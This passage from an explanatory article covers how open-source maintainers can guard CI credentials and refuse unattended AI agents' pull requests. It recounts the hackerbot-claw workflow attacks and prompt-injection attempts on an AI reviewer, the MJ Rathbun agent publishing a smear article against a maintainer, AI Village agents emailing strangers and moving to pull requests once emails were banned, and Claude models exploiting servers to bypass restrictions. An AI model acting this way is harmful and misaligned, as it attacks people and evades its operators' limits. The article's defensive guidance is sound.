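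The cap hinders her least. It only affects people who already have a pull request open, so it also does little about agents that visit each project once. Settings that reliably stop those agents also stop her, because to a maintainer both are strangers with a single pull request. Vouching and assignment still give her a way to contribute, but only if a maintainer has time to reply.

When GitHub introduced the collaborators-only setting for pull requests, one developer called it "anti-OSS" and said it would shut out new members. He wanted GitHub to detect agents' pull requests and let projects block only those. Others answered that maintainers have always been free to refuse contributions. Both points are fair, but there is no reliable way to recognise agents that don't identify themselves, and his alternative would need one.

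Agents made contributing possible for some of the newcomers these limits could shut out. Koc says a good proportion of the first-time pull requests OpenClaw merged came from people who weren't developers. They had a specific problem, used an agent to write a change, and finished it with the maintainers' help. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved. More of them said new contributors need extra mentoring than said they need less, so letting these people in also takes maintainers' time.

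Maintainers can also shut newcomers out without changing any setting, by no longer preparing tasks for them. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* followed 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025. Before January 2024, 0.91% of new issues had a newcomer label, and afterwards 0.63% did. Newcomers kept taking up about 27% of the labelled issues, but projects merged only 42.2% of their pull requests for these issues in the last year of the study, down from 61.9% two years earlier.

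Unattended agents probably didn't start this decline, since it began almost a year before the earliest agent pull requests in AIDev. Of the 30 projects that used such labels, seven showed a clear fall, two a rise and 21 no trend. Spam does seem to have mattered in some projects. The video downloader yt-dlp introduced protections against it in August 2024, and its use of the label then dropped sharply.

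The fall in merged work may reflect submissions by agents rather than worse results for human newcomers. The researchers excluded registered bots but counted any ordinary account making its first pull request to a project as a newcomer. That would include agents using ordinary accounts, as Kai Gritun later did, and their rejected submissions would lower the merge rate.

Godot went 17 months without giving any issue a newcomer label. During that time it revised its contribution guidelines to reduce spam, and then it started using the label again.

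## How to keep unreviewed submissions from running or being merged

A project that accepts pull requests from strangers can still decide whether to run their code and whether to merge it. It first has to decide whether to run the code, because automatic tests can start within seconds of someone opening a pull request.

### What an open pull request can start

CI has to run a change to test it. For the leap-year fix, that means running the stranger's version of the date library, along with any tests and scripts the stranger has changed, on a machine the project uses for CI.

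Running tests on unreviewed submissions usually just wastes computing time. Suppose a library's tests take 12 minutes on each of five versions of its programming language. Each round of tests then uses an hour of machine time, so an agent that pushes ten corrections uses ten hours. Other contributors' tests may have to wait.

Credentials are the more serious risk. A workflow (a set of automated steps on GitHub Actions) can hold a token for the repository and secrets such as the password for publishing a release. Whether a stranger's code can reach these credentials depends mainly on which of two triggers starts the workflow.

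| | Ordinary trigger (`pull_request`) | Privileged trigger (`pull_request_target`) |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Read-only for pull requests from forks | The project's own, which can include write access |
| Secrets | Withheld from forks | Available |
| Approval of newcomers' runs | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Workflow file | The version in the pull request | The version on the project's default branch |

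GitHub (2021) describes the read-only token, and GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) introduced the rule in the table's bottom right cell. The privileged trigger exists because some jobs, such as a report that depends on private packages, need more access. It becomes dangerous when the workflow also runs code from the pull request. Datadog Security Labs found in 2026 that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow with a dangerous trigger or a related weakness.

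### Approval before the tests run

When a first-time contributor's tests are waiting for approval, GitHub advises maintainers to check changes to workflow files especially carefully. GitHub deletes any run that has waited more than 30 days, so a maintainer who ignores an agent's first pull request uses no computing time on it.

An agent with one merged typo fix no longer counts as a first-time contributor, so a rule that requires approval only for first-time contributors no longer applies to it. A project can instead require approval for all external contributors. Guideflow's *How to require approval for fork pull request workflows* shows how to find this setting. No approval setting covers the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger, though. GitHub explains that the approval rules are meant to prevent unexpected use of computing resources, so a project shouldn't rely on them to protect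 its credentials.

Requiring approval before workflows run delays finding out whether an agent's code passes its tests. GitHub therefore let administrators turn off the requirement for Copilot's pull requests (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

### Read-only tokens and withheld secrets

A maintainer can approve a harmful change by mistake, so the tests should also run with as little access as possible. A workflow for the date library could look like this:

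```yaml
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    timeout-minutes: 90
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - run: ./run-tests.sh
```

The first line selects the ordinary trigger. The permissions let the tests read the code but not change it, even when the pull request comes from someone with write access, and the time limit stops a test that hangs. The password for publishing releases belongs in a separate workflow that pull requests can't start, as Robinson (2026) recommends in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation.

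GitHub has made several of its defaults safer since then. On 18 June GitHub (2026) released version 7 of "checkout", the standard step for downloading code into a workflow. It blocks the most common ways of fetching a stranger's code under the privileged trigger. A month later GitHub added the same block to older versions, but workflows fixed to one exact version don't receive it automatically. Careful projects may miss it, because Robinson and others recommend fixing outside components to an exact version to prevent tampering. The block also doesn't cover every way of fetching code, and a project can switch it off.

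GitHub has also restricted the cache, which stores files from one run so that later runs can reuse them. Previously, an outsider could use a privileged run to put altered files in the cache, where a trusted run could reuse them. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) prevents this by letting runs with untrusted triggers read the main cache but not write to it.

Since July, GitHub has also held potentially malicious workflow runs in public repositories until someone with write access approves them in a logged-in web session (GitHub, 2026). An attacker who has stolen only a token can't approve them.

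### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In early 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw searched public projects for weak automation settings and attacked the projects that had them. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), a report from the security company StepSecurity, lists seven repositories targeted between 21 February and 2 March. The account ran its own code in most of them, though the report gives the number as at least four in one place and at least six in another.

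The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The attacker stole a token with broad permissions, made the repository private, put an empty one in its place and deleted years of releases. The company behind Trivy later restored public access.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, was also a target but suffered much less. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, report that the attacker ran code in one of the company's workflows and added a branch with a harmless commit. Organisation-wide rules blocked changes to the main branch and release tags, and the workflow held no critical secrets. This is Datadog's own account, but it draws on GitHub's audit logs. The attacker ran code in both projects but did less damage at Datadog, largely because the credentials within reach there allowed less.

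A project also has to set its limits in advance because malicious code can start running before a scanner raises an alert. The attacker's code started 17 seconds after the first malicious pull request opened, and Datadog's AI system for scanning incoming changes raised an alert at 33 seconds. That attempt failed, but another succeeded about 18 minutes later. Datadog fixed the workflow the same day.

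Robinson mostly recommends the safeguards above: minimal permissions, a maintainer's approval before outsiders' workflows run, and mandatory review of any change to the automation.

The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent, but a person probably did some of the preparation. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* links it to a throwaway account that had tried the same technique a month earlier. The campaign therefore shows what someone can do by aiming an agent at badly configured projects. It doesn't suggest that agents looking for bugs to fix start attacking projects on their own.

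### Protected branches and required review

A protected branch accepts changes only under rules that the project sets. The date library could require every change to its main branch to arrive as a pull request, pass the tests and be approved by someone other than its author. Strangers can't merge anything even without these rules, so the rules mainly restrict people and programs with write access, including the project's own agents, a maintainer in a hurry and anyone who has stolen a maintainer's token. They work less well for a project with one maintainer, because nobody else can approve that maintainer's changes.

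A project can set a stricter rule for some files by listing the people responsible for them in a file called CODEOWNERS and requiring those people's approval for any change. Robinson recommends doing this for workflow files. AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md need the same protection, because a bad instruction in either could mislead every agent that later works on the project.

Since 1 September 2026, an administrator can let Copilot's approvals count towards the required number, so a required approval no longer has to come from a person, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and a repository's administrators can limit it to chosen files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's, so an agent can't get a small change approved and then add a large one under the same approval.

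A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A project that turns on approvals should check whether one Copilot tool's approval can now satisfy the rule for another's pull request. Maintainers who want a person to read every change should leave the option off. Otherwise, they could limit it to files where a mistake does little harm, such as a list of translators.

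### Merges within two minutes

Projects often merge agents' work with no visible review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* compared agents' pull requests from the AIDev dataset with human ones from the same repositories and period, December 2024 to July 2025. The main comparison covers 280 repositories, each with more than 100 stars and at least ten pull requests of each kind. It uses at most the 200 most recent pull requests of each kind per repository, so that a few busy projects don't dominate.

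Among pull requests that projects had merged or closed, 9.6% of those from agents and 2.9% of those from people were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment. The human figure is slightly too low because human pull requests were tracked for almost a year longer, which added slow ones to the total. Without those, it would be about 3.2%, still only a third of the agents' rate.

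Many of these agents were working for the project's own developers. Owners or members of the repository had started 43.8% of the agents' pull requests, and collaborators or earlier contributors another 32.1%. Outsiders had started only 3.7%, and the records don't show who started the rest. A project's own developer may already have read the code while working with the agent, and the records don't show whether a person or a program merged it. The 9.6% therefore measures how often no review was recorded, and is weak evidence of how often projects merge work from outsiders' agents without reading it.

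Of the 316 repositories in the study, 169 had instruction files for agents. Only 7 had a stated policy on agents' contributions, which was too few to test whether such a policy makes a difference.

The study's main finding is that the repository matters more for agents' pull requests than for people's. Differences between repositories accounted for 30% of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open (1.09 between repositories and 2.53 within them, on a logarithmic scale), compared with 17% for people's. Part of this gap may arise before anyone reviews the code, because the size of agents' pull requests also varied more from one repository to another.

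An average across many projects is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. Maintainers can instead count how many agent pull requests their own project merged within two minutes and ask whoever merged them whether anyone read the code.

### Whether an AI reviewer can replace a person

The evidence at first seems to be against AI reviewers. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and colleagues studied agents' pull requests whose reviews contained comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45.2% of those that only AI tools had commented on (127 of 281) and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on (804 of 1,176).

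This difference doesn't show that AI review caused the lower rate. Maintainers may be more likely to comment on a pull request they already want. Suppose reviews have no effect, and projects merge 80% of promising pull requests and 20% of unpromising ones. The same two rates would appear if 80% of the pull requests with human comments were promising, but only 42% of those with AI comments.

The AI-only and human groups also differ in other ways. A pull request that a maintainer read and closed without commenting would still count as AI-only. Some of the "reviewers" were security scanners, which tend to comment when they find a possible fault. One of them commented on 36 of the 98 AI-only pull requests that projects closed. About 20% of the AI-only group was still open, twice the share in the human group. A lower merge rate is also a good result if an AI reviewer correctly points out a serious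 bug.

Chowdhury and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human reviewers' comments but on 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI tools. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,416 comments that bots left on 4,532 agent pull requests. Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge, and their comments were less relevant on average. Both correlations were weak (about 0.2), and difficult changes may attract more comments. All these tools date from 2025 or earlier.

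AI tools already review many agent pull requests. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million agent pull requests on public GitHub from January 2024 to April 2026. AI tools had reviewed 248,641 (8.8%) of them. In 208,145 cases, the same product, most often Copilot, had written and reviewed the code.

The number of comments gives no sign that products are more lenient when reviewing their own work. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other products. Two of the other three reviewers with enough data showed a similar gap, and the third showed almost none. However, the products may have been reviewing different kinds of changes, and a reviewer can leave many comments and still miss a serious bug.

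The study recorded only AI reviews, so people may also have read many of the pull requests. It didn't measure whether the reviews were correct, or whether an AI reviewer overlooks mistakes that a similar model makes when writing code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose testing this by planting known faults in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model or an independent one. Until someone runs that test, a project has little basis for treating a second AI tool as an independent check.

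An AI reviewer is also exposed to prompt injection. hackerbot-claw tried this twice on a reviewer that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Sharma, the reviewer detected both attempts, and it had no tools for changing files anyway. But an attacker can keep trying, and Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that 100 attempts give a 21.7% chance of manipulating Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. If the reviewer can only comment, a successful attempt produces a misleading comment that a maintainer may still catch, but if its approval counts towards merging, the attempt removes one of the main branch's protections.

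## What happens when an agent's work is refused

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that reviewers left no clear explanation on 67.9% of the rejected pull requests in its sample, and it notes that Devin automatically withdraws its own inactive pull requests. An agent that checks for comments on a timer can also respond to a refusal. The self-directed agent MJ Rathbun responded in February 2026 with its attack on the Matplotlib maintainer who had closed its pull request.

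### Pull request 31132

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month. He found a way to make the library slightly faster and described the solution in issue 31130, with measurements of the gain. In *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh (2026) says that writing the issue took him longer than making the change himself would have. The issue had the label "Good first issue" so that a beginner could learn from it with the maintainers' help.

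On 10 February MJ Rathbun opened pull request 31132 in response. Its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, was ten days old, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI safety. The agent ran on OpenClaw and kept a blog. In one post, *First Open Source Contribution*, Rathbun (2026) describes a script that replaced all 52 uses of one function across 20 files with faster alternatives. The CI build failed almost immediately because the replacement works for simple lists of numbers but not for tables.

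The agent then changed only the uses it considered safe, in three files. The description, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, gives speed gains of 24% and 36% and credits both figures to the issue. The agent had therefore taken the problem, the solution and the measurements from an issue that Shambaugh wrote for beginners.

Shambaugh closed the pull request with a two-line comment, which DeepakNess quotes in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*. Shambaugh pointed out that the account's website described an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". Matplotlib's policy also requires a person who can show that they understand the change. Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, explained the policy at more length in the same thread.

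After Shambaugh closed the pull request, the maintainers discussed the change further and decided that the speed gain depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone. One reader of his blog argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code for that reason, but the maintainers hadn't yet reached that conclusion when he closed the request.

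### The attack and the apology

About half an hour after the closure, the agent posted a link in the thread to an article on its website. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces parts of it. In the article, which was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's name in the title, the agent accused him of prejudice and claimed that he had closed the pull request because he was insecure and feared that AI would replace him. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider web for personal information, and it presented some invented details as facts. A second article listed lessons from the dispute, one of which was to fight back.

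The agent published an apology on 11 February, which is saved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. The agent admitted that the attack was personal and unfair, and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept opening pull requests in other projects. OpenClaw agents start each session remembering only what is in their files, so a promise in a blog post affects later work only if it is also in a file that the agent loads.

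Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. Most appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's article, rather than where people had read his account or the full thread. This is his impression, not a count. He spent hours that day writing a public reply. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. It withdrew the article and apologised.

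### The operator's standing orders

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. *The Operator Came Forward* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

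The agent's main task was to find bugs in science-related open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator told it to set up timed jobs for almost everything and to manage them itself. These jobs used GitHub's command-line program to:

- check for mentions of the agent
- discover repositories
- fork them, commit changes and open pull requests
- respond to issues

The operator also told the agent to blog often, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages from it. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent was bringing comments to a person, who chose not to check its answers. The operator says the only guidance the agent got after reporting the angry reaction to its article was to act more professionally.

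OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. The version the operator published calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not back down when it is right. It forbids leaking private information and being an "asshole", and allows everything else. It never tells the agent to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is, since it contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to bypass a model's safety training.

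The agent could edit this file, though it was supposed to tell the operator when it did. Spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote the lines about God and free speech. It is less clear who wrote "Don't stand down". In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator did not know when that line was added, and suspected that the agent's settings had drifted after it joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

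An instruction not to back down could plausibly cause an agent to reply angrily to a refusal, but nobody has tested this. A researcher could test it by giving the same model a simulated refusal many times, half with this file and half with OpenClaw's default one, and comparing the replies. It would be harder to show that the file caused the angry reply in February, because the operator hasn't said which model was running then.

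### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval | 75% | It was active day and night, it wrote faster than a person could, and the operator denies involvement |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send messages at any time, stayed anonymous and waited six days to come forward |
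| A person was pretending to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people had posed as agents on Moltbook |

The best evidence for the first explanation is the account's record on GitHub. *Forensics and More Fallout* (Shambaugh, 2026) shows that the account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack 8 hours into that period. One person could hardly have done all that by hand, which is strong evidence against the third explanation.

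The same record doesn't distinguish the first explanation from the second. The operator could have sent a ten-word message during those first eight hours without leaving a trace on GitHub or changing the agent's pace. The operator's denial is somewhat credible because the operator also admitted to barely supervising the agent, but anyone who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to say the same.

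Sceptics add that this kind of behaviour is easy to prompt. A commenter on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) wrote that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Another, on Shambaugh's blog, noted that an operator wouldn't need to ask for a smear, because a request for an emotional argument against discrimination might be enough, and a model is less likely to refuse it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and pointed to Moltbook, where much of the supposed AI activity was clearly human.

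The agent's logs might have shown whether anyone ordered the attack, but the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). It seems more likely than not that nobody did. Shambaugh's 75% is a reasonable guess, though it is one person's judgement and he was the target.

### Which control could have stopped it

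The choice of controls depends on whether the operator wanted the attack, because a check by the operator is useless if they did. The table is based on the assumption that the agent acted alone.

| Step | Possible control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for projects | An enforced list of allowed repositories | Keeps it out, unless the operator listed Matplotlib |
| It selects a newcomer issue | A program that checks for an opt-out first | Stops it, if the operator had installed one |
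| It opens the pull request | GitHub's limit on accounts less than a day old | None, as the account was ten days old |
| | A cap of one open pull request | None, as this was its first |
| | GitHub's limit to prior contributors | Stops it, along with the beginners the issue was for |
| CI tests the change | Automatic tests | Found the mistake in the first version, but can't tell who should do the task |
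| The maintainer closes it | A block at the same moment | Keeps the link out of the thread, but the article still appears |
| It publishes the attack | A person's approval of every public text | Stops it, if the person reads the text |
| It continues for days | The operator shuts it down | Stops it at once |

Matplotlib's maintainers had no good option at any of these steps, because the only platform limit that would have worked also excludes beginners. The agent's operator could have acted in several ways, and the easiest was to read the replies the agent was already offering to show.

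A restricted token would have offered only partial protection. GitHub hosted the agent's website from a repository in the agent's own account, and Shambaugh notes that the blog posts, comments and pull request all went through the same command-line program. A token limited to the agent's own repositories would have prevented the pull request, and therefore its refusal, but it would still have let the agent publish an article about some other disagreement. An operator who gives an agent a public website needs a separate check on what the agent publishes there.

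### The AI Village emails

Seven weeks earlier, another group of agents had annoyed well-known programmers by thanking them. The agents were part of AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage in which agents built on models from several companies each control a computer and pursue a shared goal. In the week before Christmas 2025, the goal was to do as many acts of kindness as possible, counting only those that the recipient confirmed were welcome.

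The agents mostly sent emails. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. The total reached 157 acts by Christmas Day, although an AI model wrote this summary and the site warns that it may contain errors. The owner of a chair-caning business replied warmly, but almost nobody else confirmed anything. The agents checked that each email was sent, which was much easier than checking whether the recipient wanted it.

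One email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded furiously. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the events from the project's published logs. Opus had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his GitHub commits, which reveals an email address even if the profile hides it. It then took several sessions over six minutes to fill in the form and press "send". Willison objected that no person had decided to take up a stranger's time.

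In an earlier two-week period, four of the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors, but most also went to addresses the agents had made up. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, conceded that he should probably have changed the agents' instructions then. On 26 December he told them not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents stopped and began to prepare contributions to open-source projects instead. Thirty-seven minutes after the first rule, he added a second rule against pull requests and comments on GitHub, and they stopped that too.

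AI Village has since required agents to get approval before they contact a real person or post on a site meant for people. The agent must submit the recipient and the text, and the operators approve the message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. They introduced this rule because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

The approval step still depends partly on the agent's obedience. When a message is refused, the agent is told not to send it, but it still has a full computer and an internet connection. Willison first thought the operators should have disabled the email accounts, then realised that an agent could register for a free one elsewhere. The rule also exempts replies to people who wrote first. That makes sense for email, but a coding agent's operator shouldn't copy it without thought, because a maintainer who closes a pull request with a comment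 has, in a sense, written to the agent.

The main difference from the MJ Rathbun case is that the recipients knew whom to blame, because each email named the project and gave its web address. Complaints arrived on 25 December, and the operators changed the rules the next day. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why.

### How current models respond to a barrier

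Newer models are much more capable than the ones behind both cases, which may make them more likely to get round an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of these cases to persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

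| Barrier | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| A university's analysis tool returned an error | Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run its own commands |
| A state agency charged a fee for data | Mythos 5 took an access token that the agency's public dashboard gives every visitor, and queried the database without paying |
| A tool for reading web pages limited the length of addresses | Several models used free link shorteners |

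None of these models was trying to cause harm, and Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. But the report is a collection of cases that went wrong, so "most" refers to those cases. It doesn't show how often Claude meets a barrier and stops, which may be far more common. The barriers in the report were technical faults, fees and limits, whereas a closed pull request is a person's decision. A model might respect that decision more, or it might treat it as another obstacle to getting its change merged.

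In a more extreme setting, a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

After their operator, Binksmith, prohibited emails, AI Village's agents turned to pull requests, which served the same goal and which no rule yet covered. They stopped as soon as he prohibited those too. A maintainer, however, is a stranger to an unattended agent, which gives the maintainer's instructions little weight. If the agent's standing instructions are to get changes merged, it may treat a closed pull request as a reason to revise the code, open another pull request or move to the next project.

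Most of Anthropic's remedies work whether or not Claude decides to stop. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company dropped some evaluations, moved others offline, tightened the tool that fetches web pages, and built software to detect and block such behaviour. Maintainers can do the same on a smaller scale by assuming that an agent may try again after a refusal and making further attempts difficult.

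### A procedure for refusing

These steps suit a pull request that breaks a project's rules and appears to come from an unattended agent. If the account stops responding after the second step, the maintainer can stop there.

1. **Save a copy.** Archive the pull request, its comments and the account's profile before doing anything that might make them disappear.
2. **Close it with a short refusal that cites the rule.** Link to the rule so that nobody has to explain it again.
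3. **Don't argue.** If the agent replies, leave the reply unanswered or lock the thread.
4. **Block the account.** On GitHub this stops it from commenting or opening pull requests in the repositories of whoever blocked it.
5. **Report it to the platform.** Include links, times and any sign of who runs the account, and ask the platform to preserve the evidence.

A refusal could read:

```text
Closing. We don't accept pull requests that no person has read
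before submission (see "Automated contributions" in
CONTRIBUTING.md). If you are a person and this is a mistake, or
if you run this account, please write to maintainers@example.org.
```

Including a contact address in the refusal matters because the maintainer may be wrong. Some of the reasons for closing that Raskin and colleagues collected are easy to check, such as a failed build, a duplicate or a breach of the project's AI policy. Another is that the work looked AI-generated. A beginner can't do much to answer that, but an address gives her a way to appeal.

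When maintainers refuse an agent's work, citing the project's rule against unreviewed agents usually works better than listing faults in the code. An agent can fix a fault in minutes and resubmit, and the maintainer then has to review the code again. The rule applies however good the code is. If the project has no such rule, the maintainer has to give another honest reason and should write the rule afterwards.

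A full explanation of a refusal is more useful in the contribution policy, where every later refusal can link to it, than in a reply to one agent. Shambaugh wrote a fuller reply to MJ Rathbun, mainly for future agents that might read the page. But agents seldom look for a project's rules, so they are even less likely to find an old thread.

A polite, brief refusal won't necessarily prevent an attack. Shambaugh's first comment was polite and brief, and the agent Shambaugh refused still attacked him. Such a refusal helps afterwards, because anyone who opens the thread can see what the maintainer wrote. If an agent publishes an attack, the maintainer can post one factual account with a link to the thread. Readers seem to have judged Shambaugh's dispute quite differently depending on which side's page they saw first.

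Maintainers should also avoid sabotaging the agent, because text planted to disrupt it can get in the way of people investigating the case. According to commenters on Shambaugh's blog, people filled MJ Rathbun's pages with hidden instructions and a string of text that makes Claude refuse to continue. Shambaugh had found that chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research the case, and the commenters suspected that this string was the cause.

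Saving a copy of an agent's pull request and posts is worth the minute it takes, because the originals can change or disappear. Somebody had already edited the description of pull request 31132 by the time Longterm Wiki copied it. A summary can't replace the full text, and Longterm Wiki's summary of the apology wrongly describes it as a post about overcoming frustrations with Matplotlib, with tips for using the library. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that the public record would survive. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, also has an entry on the case.

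### When nobody knows who the operator is

Under GitHub's terms, whoever registered MJ Rathbun's account is responsible for it, but that doesn't help anyone find the person. Shambaugh points out that anyone can run OpenClaw on their own computer without registering, and that joining Moltbook requires only an unverified X account. The AI Incident Database lists MJ Rathbun itself as the "deployer", although that term refers to whoever put the system to use.

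The agent posted an argument against holding its operator responsible. It wrote that a boss can correct or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can revoke an agent's token, require approval for its messages or switch it off, as this one eventually did. The agent also wrote that the guidance to stop arguing with maintainers had come only after the attack. The operator's failure to give that guidance beforehand makes the operator more responsible.

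Whether the operator ordered the attack affects how much blame they deserve, and possibly how the law would treat it, but they were in a position to prevent it either way. By their own account, the operator gave the agent a website, sent it to look for strangers' projects, and told it to answer people without asking. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which documented ten substantial vulnerabilities in autonomous agents over two weeks of experiments, leaves the question of responsibility open and calls on legal scholars and policymakers to address it.

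Model providers might notice abuse and cut off the customer, but MJ Rathbun's operator spread the work over several providers. If an agent runs an open model on its operator's computer, no provider is watching it. The platform can still suspend an account without knowing who is behind it, and may have an email address or connection records that a maintainer can't see.

Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and make platforms enforce these requirements. Researchers have begun to study how to trace agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), for example, covers agents used for romance scams and fake legal threats. Full identification has a drawback, though, because many people have good reasons to contribute to open source under pseudonyms.

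A smaller step would be for platforms to require every automated account to list an address where a person answers, and to suspend the account if nobody replies within a few days. A maintainer could then get an agent stopped without learning its operator's name. Shambaugh took a similar approach when he was looking for the operator in his case. He offered to talk anonymously and asked anyone who came forward to prove they controlled the agent by posting a unique key from one of its accounts.
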